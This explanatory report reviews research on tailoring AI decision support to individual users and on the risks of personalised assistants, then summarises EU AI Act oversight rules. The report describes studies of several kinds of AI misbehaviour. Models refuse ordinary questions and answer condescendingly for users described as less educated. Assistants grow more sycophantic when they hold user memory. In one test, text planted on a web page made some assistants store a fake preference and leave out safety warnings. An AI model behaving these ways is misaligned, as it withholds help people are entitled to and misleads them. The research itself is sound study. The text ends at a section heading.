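Over-reliers scored 6 points higher with the tailored system than when they always saw advice (p = .006). Among other users, the differences between versions could be due to chance. Across all users, the tailored system did no better than always showing advice.

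The trial also allows a comparison with a simpler system that shows every user advice when the AI is certain and none when it is uncertain. Over-reliers with the tailored version and other users with the mismatched version both received advice under these rules, and they scored 3 and 8 points above the AI, respectively. If everyone had used these rules, the average would have been about 6 points above the AI, compared with 4 for tailoring. The margin of error on this difference is about 3 points, so the uniform rules may not be more accurate, but there is no sign that tailoring improved on them.

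The uniform rules also seem to have suited the careful users in other ways. They were faster with the over-reliers' rules than with their own (40 seconds per puzzle against 51) and rated the AI as more helpful.

The first experiment included a smaller version of the same comparison. Careful users there scored level with the AI under the over-reliers' rules and 3 points above it under their own, with about 24 people in each group. When the two experiments are combined and weighted by precision, careful users score about 2 points lower under their own rules than under the over-reliers' rules, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The benefit to over-reliers is well supported, but it seems to come from hiding wrong advice, which the system could have done for everyone.

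### How the system changed careful users

Swaroop and colleagues tried to explain why careful users were slow with the rules designed for them. In the first experiment, these users received a random mixture of help for ten minutes before the rules changed. They seem to have learned to check each recommendation. In the second half of the session, they accepted only 22% of wrong recommendations, whichever version they used.

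In the second experiment, the rules changed after about six minutes. Careful users who moved to the tailored rules then accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, while those who continued with random help accepted 18%. Some had learned to check the AI, but others accepted whatever it recommended or ignored it altogether, and those who ignored it were much slower.

This exploratory analysis suggests that a system may classify someone as careful and then make them less careful by giving them advice on almost every case. The system would need to keep testing its users and revising their classifications.

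### How well two probes work

The 92% figure probably overstates how well probes would identify people who over-rely on AI in practice. Only about 37 people saw the best kind of probe, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 97%. The researchers also chose that kind because it had performed best of the four, so its result may be partly due to chance.

A larger problem is that the researchers defined over-reliers by their behaviour throughout the first ten minutes, which included the probes meant to predict it. At the speed participants worked, they would have seen about six flawed recommendations in that time. Even if everyone were equally likely to accept each one, responses to two of them would correctly predict whether a person was in the upper or lower half about 65% of the time, because those two responses counted towards the total.

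Tailoring depends on predicting how people will behave later, and in the alien-puzzle experiments, classifying people by their early behaviour was wrong for about 23% of them. At that error rate, the bank in the earlier example would keep less than a third of the possible gain from tailoring. It would keep about three-quarters if it misclassified only 8%.

Questionnaires were still not a dependable alternative. Over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition and openness in the first experiment, but neither link was significant in the larger second experiment. In the second, over-reliers scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, which the first had not measured.

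In both experiments, over-reliers said they had put in less effort and had felt less free to choose whether to do the task. The probes may therefore partly detect a lack of interest in a paid online task. A doctor who accepts wrong advice may do so for other reasons, such as a heavy workload, and may need different help.

### Showing wrong advice at work

A wrong recommendation could harm a real patient, unlike a fictional alien, so a hospital could test doctors on old cases with known diagnoses instead. But Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors would recognise a fake patient, and people may check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Airport baggage screening already uses similar tests, but to keep staff alert rather than to decide what help each person should get.

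If the hospital hid probes among real cases, it would have to correct any wrong advice before a doctor acted on it. The correction would reveal the probe and give the doctor feedback. Jones and colleagues found that feedback made people warier of an assistant that had often been wrong. After a few corrected probes, a doctor might start to reject the system's good advice, and their responses to the probes would no longer reflect how they usually behave.

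A bank could wait for the AI to make its own errors instead of planting them, but this would be slower, and the bank often would not know which recommendations had been wrong. For example, if an officer rejects a loan on the AI's advice, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Learning from earlier users

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that draws on many more facts about the user and the case. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, considering the person's goals, health and preferences. The system could give four kinds of help:

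- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as a statement that pilates improves flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

To choose between them, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from past results which actions lead to the greatest reward. They first collected decisions from 142 people who received help largely at random. Then they sorted each decision by five facts:

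- whether the user was high or low in need for cognition
- how well the user had done on three opening questions without help
- how well the user had done so far on questions about the same concept
- which of four concepts the question tested, such as safety or the person's goals
- whether the AI's recommendation was right.

Four concepts and four yes-or-no facts give 4 × 2⁴ = 64 possible situations. For each situation *s* and kind of help *a*, the software kept an estimate of the help's value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and updated it after each decision in the data:

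new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × (best *Q* in the next situation) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Once the estimates had settled, the system gave new users the kind of help with the highest estimated value in their situation. The full set of these choices, one for each situation, is called a policy.

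For the policy aimed at accuracy, the reward was a correct answer to the current question, and the researchers set γ to zero. The formula then reduces to

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

This is roughly a running average of how often people answered correctly with that help in that situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a later account of the same work, recommends reinforcement learning partly because it can factor in how help given now affects later decisions. The accuracy policy did not use that ability and amounted to a table listing the most successful kind of help for each of 64 situations.

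Many entries in the table must have been uncertain. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions, an average of about 13 for each combination of the 64 situations and four kinds of help. With so few decisions, the standard error of each success rate would be about 14 percentage points. Patterns that appear across many situations are more reliable than any single entry.

### What the accuracy policy adapted to

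The clearest pattern was in how the policy responded when the AI was wrong. It mostly gave no help to people high in need for cognition, and it gave people low in need for cognition either no help or a button. When the AI was right, the policy usually showed both groups the AI's recommendation and explanation, or sometimes the explanation alone.

The two policies were more alike than they seem. In the original data, people low in need for cognition pressed the button 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Because they rarely pressed it, the button also hid wrong advice from them.

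The researchers tested whether need for cognition affected the accuracy policy by splitting the participants into two random groups 1,000 times and relearning the policies each time. In 10% of these splits, the policies differed more between the random groups than between the real ones, so the trait had no clear effect on which help was best for accuracy.

The researchers then tested the policies on new participants. In the first trial, with 316 people, the AI was wrong on six of 21 questions. People high and low in need for cognition both chose more accurately with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. The second trial had 964 people, and the AI was wrong on four of 15 questions. The accuracy policy again did better in both groups than always showing a recommendation and explanation. It also did better than always showing only the explanation or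 choosing the help at random.

The adaptive system's results are strong, but none of the uniform alternatives selectively hid wrong advice. Unlike in the alien puzzles, no users received the policy designed for the other need-for-cognition group. The trials therefore cannot show whether adapting to the trait improved accuracy.

A rule that ignored the user could plausibly have produced similar results. In the first trial, people high in need for cognition averaged 59% without help and 75% with the accuracy policy. Suppose that a uniform rule hid every wrong recommendation, and that people then scored 59% on those questions. They would need to score only about 81% on the questions where the AI was right to reach 75% overall:

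(15/21 × 81%) + (6/21 × 59%) = about 75%

This group outperformed the AI, which was right 71.4% of the time. In the second trial, the group that clearly outperformed the AI was people low in need for cognition, who were right 77% of the time compared with the AI's 73%. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the AI, because the policy used information about which recommendations were wrong and the AI did not. There were only two sets of exercises to choose from, so a system with that information could have been right every time by recommending the other set whenever a recommendation was wrong.

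### When the AI's certainty is imperfect

Harvard's engineering school describes the system as accounting for the AI's confidence, but in the trials the measure of confidence was whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to separate the effects of the policy from those of a poor estimate of confidence.

An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and people are right 85% of the time when they see correct advice, 35% when they see wrong advice and 60% when they see none.

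| Rule for everyone | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Always show advice | 70 |
| Hide advice exactly when it is wrong | 77.5 |
| Hide advice when the AI reports low confidence | 71 |

The last row assumes that the AI reports low confidence in 60% of the cases it gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. Hiding the low-confidence recommendations removes 18 wrong ones, which adds 4.5 correct decisions, and 14 right ones, which loses 3.5. The net gain is one correct decision, so most of the benefit disappears even though the AI's confidence is a useful guide to its errors. A company might gain more by first improving the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty than by building profiles of its users.

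### Help with decisions or help with learning

The help that best supports a decision may not be the best for learning a skill. Buçinca and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to promote learning. It was rewarded when the participant correctly answered a later question without help. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so future rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones.

Need for cognition clearly affected this policy (p = .002). The policy more often gave people low in the trait an explanation alone or a button, both of which leave the user with more to do. People high in the trait seem to think about a full recommendation anyway, so they needed less prompting.

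In the first trial, people low in need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after using the learning policy than after using the accuracy policy (p = .02). But they did about as well after always seeing the full recommendation and explanation as they did after using the learning policy. People high in need for cognition learned about the same amount with every version. In the second trial, neither group learned detectably more with the learning policy than with any other.

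Learning was also hard to measure. If people have a 60% chance of answering each of six final questions correctly, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The second trial had nine final questions, which reduces this to about 16 points, but participants had fewer questions to practise on. Both tests came immediately after the session, so they did not measure what people would remember a week later.

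Explanations without recommendations may have improved learning without any tailoring. In the second trial, people low in need for cognition who always received an explanation alone learned more than those who always received a recommendation too, but they also over-relied more on the AI. Both results only just reached significance (p = .04), and an overall test of all the versions found no difference in learning. If the results are right, a company would have to choose between better decisions now and more skilled staff later, even if it tailored the help.

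A third policy gave equal weight to accuracy and learning. It was about as accurate as the accuracy policy, and the researchers found no difference in learning between it and the learning policy. Because no policy clearly improved learning in that trial, these results do not show that one policy can achieve both aims.

### Learning from each new user

The exercise system learned in advance from other people's decisions, so it could treat a new user only as a member of a type, such as someone low in need for cognition who had done badly on the opening questions. Bhatt and colleagues' software, Modiste, learns from the new user's own results instead.

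It uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns which form of support is most likely to lead to a correct decision, given the features of the case. Each time, the method either uses the support that has worked best so far or tries another that might work better. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler choosing among several of them faces the same choice.

For each case, Modiste follows this procedure:

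1. Estimate how likely the user is to make an error with each form of support, starting from 50% for all of them.
2. Adjust the estimates in favour of forms it knows little about, and show the form with the lowest adjusted error.
3. Record whether the user's answer was right, and update the estimates.

The researchers tried two ways of estimating the error. One treats it as a weighted sum of the case's features. The other finds the most similar cases the user has already seen with that form of support and averages the error on those.

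The adjustment in the second step makes the system explore, which means it sometimes tries a form of support that does not currently look best. Without exploration, a few unlucky mistakes with a good form could lead the system to abandon it permanently. But exploration also gives some users worse help than the system could have given them.

Suppose a user is right 80% of the time with one form of support and 60% with another. A simple system tries each form in ten cases, then keeps the one with better results. During this trial, the user makes two fewer correct decisions on average than with the better form alone. The system then has about a one-in-six chance of keeping the worse form, and this risk reduces correct decisions by another 2.5 on average over the next 80 cases. Over all 100 cases, the user therefore makes about 4.5 fewer correct decisions than with the better form throughout.

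Now suppose that the same form is best for four users in five. If the company gave that form to everyone, each user in the remaining fifth would lose 20 correct decisions per 100 cases, an average of four across all users. Over 100 cases, learning about each person would be slightly worse than giving everyone the same form. Over 1,000 cases, it would be better, because trying each form 50 times would lose about 12 correct decisions per user, compared with 40 if everyone got the same form.

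A bandit shifts gradually towards the better form, so it usually uses the worse form on fewer cases than this simple system does. It could reduce that number further by starting with the form that suited most earlier users and switching only when a person's results suggested that another form suited them better. But if the best support depends on the case as well as the user, the bandit has to learn about more combinations. The image task that Bhatt and colleagues used had 15, from five kinds of animal and three forms of support.

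Their trial, unlike those of the exercise system, included a policy that varied the support by case but not by user. Personalised support led to fewer errors than this policy on the image task, but had no clear benefit on written questions.

The software needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, which is often impossible to get at work. Participants in the trial also found out after every case whether they and the support had been correct, which could have taught them when to rely on the support.

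### Comparing the user's chances with the AI's

Another approach is to estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about a case. Ma and colleagues tested this with 293 people in *Who Should I Trust* (2023). According to Bhatt and colleagues, the system learned from people's earlier decisions when to show them the AI's support, using a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests).

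The comparison uses information about both the person and the case, but people need to be treated differently only if they are good at different cases. Suppose an AI is right about 75% of mortgages and 75% of business loans. The next table shows two officers' chances of being right without the AI.

| | Mortgages | Business loans |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 90% | 60% |
| Second officer | 60% | 90% |

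The first officer could decide mortgages alone and follow the AI on business loans, while the second followed the AI on mortgages and decided business loans alone. If the two kinds of loan are equally common, each officer would then be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 75% under a rule that treated them alike. But if both officers were strong on mortgages and weak on business loans, the bank could reach 82.5% by showing the AI's advice only for business loans, without estimating anyone's ability.

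In practice, officers would sometimes reject advice they should follow, and the bank would have to estimate the percentages from past cases. Buçinca and colleagues report that this system and a similar one by Noti and Chen enabled people working with AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. This is evidence that choosing when to advise can work, but it does not show how much of the benefit depended on knowing the individual.

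### Responding to trust as it changes

A system can also respond to how much someone trusts it at a given moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with laypeople and doctors in a 2026 study. When trust was low, users saw an explanation supporting the AI's recommendation. When trust was high, they saw reasons the recommendation might be wrong, or had to pause before answering. These measures reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

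Because "up to" refers to the best results, a typical benefit would be smaller. The same rule applied to everyone. A person who became more trusting during a session would start seeing opposing explanations instead of supporting ones, so the system does not need a lasting profile of each user. This fits the evidence that people's reliance changes with experience and feedback.

The system has to outperform one that gives reasons for and against every recommendation before we can conclude that responding to trust matters. Balanced explanations might help both trusting and sceptical users without anyone having to measure their trust. Trust is also difficult to measure, since people's ratings of it are only weakly related to what they do.

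Even an accurate measure of trust does not reveal whether the current recommendation is wrong. On a two-option question, a pause or an opposing explanation improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × fall in acceptance of wrong advice > p × fall in acceptance of right advice

where p is the share of recommendations that are right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the fall for wrong advice must be more than four times the fall for right advice. A highly trusting user of a very accurate system may be relying on it appropriately, in which case an interruption could do more harm than good.

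### Short tasks with known answers

The alien-puzzle sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the typical participant finished the second exercise trial in about 14. People had little time to get bored with the system's prompts or work out how it chose their help. With longer use at work, they might learn that a missing recommendation means the AI is unsure, or start pressing a button out of habit.

The alien-puzzle trial also excluded 112 of its 652 recruits because they failed the practice questions. People who struggle with a task may be especially likely to over-rely on AI, so the trial probably missed some of those who most needed help.

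The next table compares the results for the three systems with the most detailed evidence.

| Trial | Basis for tailoring | Compared with | Result | Who gained | Same case-based rules for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, alien puzzles | Response to two probes, difficulty, whether advice was wrong | Advice always shown, random help, the other group's rules | No overall gain over always showing advice | Over-reliers | Available indirectly, and at least as good as tailoring |
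| Buçinca and colleagues, exercise choices, accuracy policy | Need for cognition, skill, concept, whether advice was wrong | Full advice always shown; in the second trial, also explanation only and random help | More accurate decisions in both trials | People high and low in need for cognition | Not tested |
| Buçinca and colleagues, exercise choices, learning policy | The same facts | The same alternatives and the accuracy policy | More learning than with the accuracy policy in the first trial only | People low in need for cognition, in the first trial | Not tested |
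| Bhatt and colleagues, images | The user's own results on similar cases | Each form of support always shown, and a common policy | Fewer errors, with five users per version | Not clear with so few users | Tested, and less accurate than the better personalised version |
| Bhatt and colleagues, written questions | The user's own results on similar cases | Human alone, language model's answers always shown, and a common policy | No better than always showing the answers | No clear gain | Tested |

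## Studies of the risks of personalised assistants

The systems in those trials mainly chose when to show advice and in what form. Commercial chatbots can also store facts about a user and use them in later answers. In several studies, this information made answers less accurate or less complete, or made assistants agree with users who were wrong. There is less evidence that a personal style makes people trust an assistant too much.

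### Advice framed around the user's background

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to judge a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. Experts recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. They answered both questions again after the conversation.

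The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but the researchers varied its style in two ways. A contextualised assistant referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies and terms from that background. A warm assistant added greetings, praise for the participant's questions and emojis. Each participant saw one of the four possible combinations.

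| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched to rejecting the budget, among those who first approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualised | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not contextualised | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone made it significantly less persuasive, while adding both made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since contextualised answers were about 21 words longer. But contextualisation lengthened the warm assistant's answers by the same amount without making it less persuasive. Personal references may have seemed out of place in a neutral tone.

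Neither cue had a detectable effect on reliance. Of the people who first approved the budget, 55% switched after talking to a contextualised assistant and 59% after talking to a non-contextualised one. The margin of error on this difference is about 11 percentage points, so contextualisation is unlikely to have raised switching by more than about 8 points. The cues also had no significant effect on trust, measured by how comfortable participants felt relying on the assistant and by how honest and unbiased they thought it was.

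Higher self-reported AI literacy did predict more reliance. Participants rated their familiarity with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", on a five-point scale. According to the researchers' model, one extra point on this scale would raise a 57% chance of switching to about 65%. Yet people who reported more literacy gave the assistant lower ratings for being honest and unbiased. A company that gave extra warnings only to people who reported low literacy or high trust could therefore miss many of those who follow the advice.

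This result does not show that people who know more about AI rely on it too much, because familiarity with technical terms may partly measure confidence and the budget question had no right answer. Khadar and colleagues, who tested AI literacy directly, found tentative signs that people with higher literacy were less likely to rely on AI inappropriately.

### Worse answers for people described as less educated

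Personal information can also affect the quality of the advice. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. One set of biographies varied education and nationality but kept hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that three models answered correctly.

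| User described as | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama did worse with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so the presence of extra text before the question probably caused much of its drop. With another set of biographies, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 2 or 3 points for less educated users. On questions designed to test common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users who wrote poor English.

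Some of Claude's errors were refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. For example, it would not tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question for other users. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

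The biographies may have exaggerated the problem. GPT-4 wrote many of them, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies contain stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their lack of schooling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version of the study in March 2026, but they tested models from early 2024.

The closest retest on newer models found much smaller gaps. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, 100 everyday questions with facts about the user in the assistant's memory. Each question had two or three critical points that the answer should include. Someone asking where to put a petrol generator in the rain, for example, needs to know that running it in a garage can cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

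Cahyono then added a line stating that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest effect was on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose answers missed a critical point 8 percentage points more often when the user spoke English as a second language. Most of the other effects were small enough to be due to chance. This could mean that newer models treat users more equally, or that a single line is a weaker cue than a stereotyped biography. The two studies also measured different failures, since Cahyono counted missing information and the earlier audit counted wrong answers and refusals.

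Users may receive worse answers even if they never describe themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency, producing about 191,000 versions. Across 34 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), answer quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. The models echoed the vocabulary and rhetorical style of the requests but not their misspellings.

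*The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that adding a user profile to memory also significantly changed 11 of 15 models' scores on tests of emotional understanding. Nearly all of the affected models did worse, and the results differed between demographic groups.

### What a stored preference leaves out

In Cahyono's tests, the models responded much more strongly to a stored preference than to a stated background. The table shows the percentage of answers that missed at least one critical point. In the last two columns, the memory described the user as anxious, bad with numbers and fond of short answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple.

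| Model | Neutral memory | Memory says the user prefers short, simple answers | Combined cues | Combined cues, with critical points listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 64 | 68 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 23 | 47 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 27 | 37 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 12 | 26 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 14 | 23 | 10 |

With the stored preference alone, between 78% and 96% of the answers that missed a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. The preference also affected answers to questions that depend on a person's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of these answers, and DeepSeek in 33%, but neither did so with neutral memory.

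Most of the missing information was left out because the answers were shorter. Across several memory cues, answers missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often than answers given without the cues, but only 3 points more often than answers of the same length. A user who asked for short answers might accept some loss of detail, but someone who asked for brevity when planning a dinner may not want it when asking about a generator months later.

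Assistants can also record preferences and traits that the user never asked them to remember. In one test, a user mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in their notes in 78% to 100% of cases. In another test, a line of visible text on a web page told AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time, and 93% and 84% of their later answers, respectively, missed a critical point. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were unaffected.

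Cahyono did not show that these omissions lead people to make worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans in 20% to 23% of cases, whatever the memory contained. But a capable model can fill in missing facts from its own knowledge, which a person asking for advice may be unable to do. No subject experts checked which points were critical.

### Assistants that agree more with the user

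Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. It is a risk because people who are wrong need an adviser who will disagree with them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether sycophancy increases when a model knows more about the user. In their study, 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each.

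The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which the narrator asked whether they had been wrong. The accounts came from an online forum whose members had judged all ten narrators to be at fault. Another model counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing by the narrator. The five models answered with no information about the user, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile extracted from those conversations.

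| Model | Sycophantic answers without user information | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

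For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalise answers may matter more than the information in the profile. They found no significant link between sycophancy and the students' gender or political views. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three memory systems with five models, also found more sycophancy with memory than with the original chat history. A substantial part of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation.

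Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, because agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users, containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Across 14 models, placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding conversations with a different user also raised it, so the effect does not depend entirely on the added text being about the same user.

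A small increase in how often an assistant agrees with its user could cancel out the benefits of tailoring. Suppose a user starts with a wrong answer to 40 of 100 questions, and personalisation makes the assistant endorse another 7% of those 40 answers instead of correcting them. That removes about 3 corrections. If the user would have accepted three-quarters of them, they make about 2 fewer correct decisions per 100, which equals the gain from perfect tailoring in the bank example.

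Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance would miss this harm, because they exclude cases in which the user's first answer and the advice agree. If an assistant endorses a user's mistake instead of disagreeing, the measures no longer count that case. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of all final decisions with and without personalisation.

### Objections to tailoring and possible replies

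One objection to tailoring by group is that it means guessing about individuals, and the survey figures on age and trust showed that such guesses are often wrong. An assistant's memory can make these mistakes last. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a pilot test in which models updated a user's profile over eight rounds of conversation. They kept earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so a wrong guess would remain until the user happened to contradict it. The researchers chose this rule to imitate how deployed systems tend to retain memories.

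Supporters of tailoring can argue that systems should adapt to what people do instead of who they are. The alien-puzzle trial tested this approach, and people who relied too much on AI advice benefited, though perhaps not because of the tailoring. But behaviour can also reveal a person's background. When Zhou and colleagues varied only how requests were written, less fluent requests received worse answers. None of these studies tested whether tailoring by identity or by behaviour treats groups more equally.

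A second objection is that a system will give less information to people it rates as less able. The natural reply is to keep the substance constant and vary only the presentation. Cahyono tested two ways of doing this. A one-line instruction not to omit important information made the models much more likely to disclose that they had left something out, but most of the missing information stayed missing. In the second method, which worked better, the model first listed what the user needed to know, without seeing their preferences, and then wrote a simple answer that had to include those points. This helped every model, but none returned to its rate with neutral memory (see the last column of the table on stored preferences).

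Developers can check whether the substance of an answer stays the same by asking the same question on behalf of different users. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) provides a benchmark that compares the facts in a model's answers across randomly selected personas. Answers with the same facts can still influence people differently. In the flood-barrier experiment, the arguments were identical, but changing only the style altered how much confidence people lost in the experts.

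Critics also worry that personalisation will make people trust an assistant more without making its advice more accurate. The flood-barrier experiment did not support this for a single conversation about an unfamiliar topic, but it tested only obvious cues, and familiarity built up over months could have a different effect. The evidence on sycophancy supports a related concern, that an assistant may please its users by agreeing with them, although GPT 5.1's results suggest that memory need not increase agreement. The sycophancy studies did not measure whether users made worse decisions.

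Finally, tailoring requires personal data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of memory in ChatGPT, notes that the system may save details without being asked. Adapting to behaviour instead of identity raises the same concern, because it requires a record of what each person does.

The usual remedy is to let users see and change what a system stores. ChatGPT, for example, displays a notice when it saves a memory and has a page for managing saved memories. None of these studies tested whether such controls prevent wrong guesses, missing information or excessive agreement. Users may also rarely use them. Jain and colleagues let students delete any exchange they did not want in the study, and only 6 of the 38 deleted any, removing 14 queries in total. However, the students may have had little to hide, and deleting an exchange from a study is different from correcting a profile.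 Users who don't know that the carbon monoxide warning was left out also have no reason to look for the setting that removed it.

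## What laws and developers' rules require for different users

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on how people should supervise AI systems, but its main oversight provisions do not require different displays for different users. They adapt oversight mostly to the system's risk, and leave organisations to choose and train the people who supervise it. Under OpenAI's rules, however, ChatGPT gives teenagers a different experience from adults.

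### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The Act separates providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them professionally. If a software company sells a credit model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank's loan officers are not deployers, because they work under the bank's authority.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover only high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

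All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to its introduction, delays to technical standards and national supervision arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, describes the same postponement for the high-risk rules as a whole.

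| Provision | What organisations must adapt | What they adapt it to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Training | Staff's knowledge, experience and education, and the context of use | Already applies |
| Article 13, instructions | Information | The system's limits and, when appropriate, the groups it assesses | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Interface and other safeguards | The system's risk, autonomy and context of use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
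| Article 26, deployers' duties | Choice of person | Competence, training and authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 50, disclosure | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | What would be obvious to an average person | August 2026 |

### Information about the system's limits

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for using a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 13*, online copy of the amended text). The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for specific groups.

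Those groups are the people the system assesses, such as loan applicants. Article 13 does not require separate instructions for new and experienced loan officers.

Information about applicants could still help every officer. Suppose three-quarters of applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed. Suppose also that a credit model judges 90% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones correctly, while officers working alone judge 80% of each group correctly.

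| Officers' rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Decide every case alone | 80% |
| Follow the model in every case | 85% |
| Follow the model only for salaried applicants | 87.5% |

An officer who knew only that the model was 85% accurate overall would do best to follow it every time. The separate figures allow a rule that does 2.5 percentage points better, and the bank can use it without knowing anything about the officer. This kind of adaptation to the case probably produced most of the improvement in trials of tailored assistance.

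Article 13 does not guarantee that these figures appear on the officer's screen. But Article 14 helps by requiring providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits.

### Interfaces that support oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

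- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Providers must make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate". A bank's supplier could reasonably read this as allowing a simpler display for trainees, but the article doesn't require one.

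The second item on the list assumes that awareness of automation bias protects people from it, but the article contains no evidence for that. An officer may know that people over-rely on AI and still be unable to tell which of 100 recommendations is wrong. In one trial that Sánchez described, AI literacy training did not fully protect physicians from automation bias.

Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested under-relied on advice far more often than they over-relied on it. A reminder about automation bias could have made their decisions worse by leading them to reject even more good advice. Article 13, by contrast, is meant to help deployers use a system's output "appropriately", which could cover both errors.

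### Choosing and training the overseer

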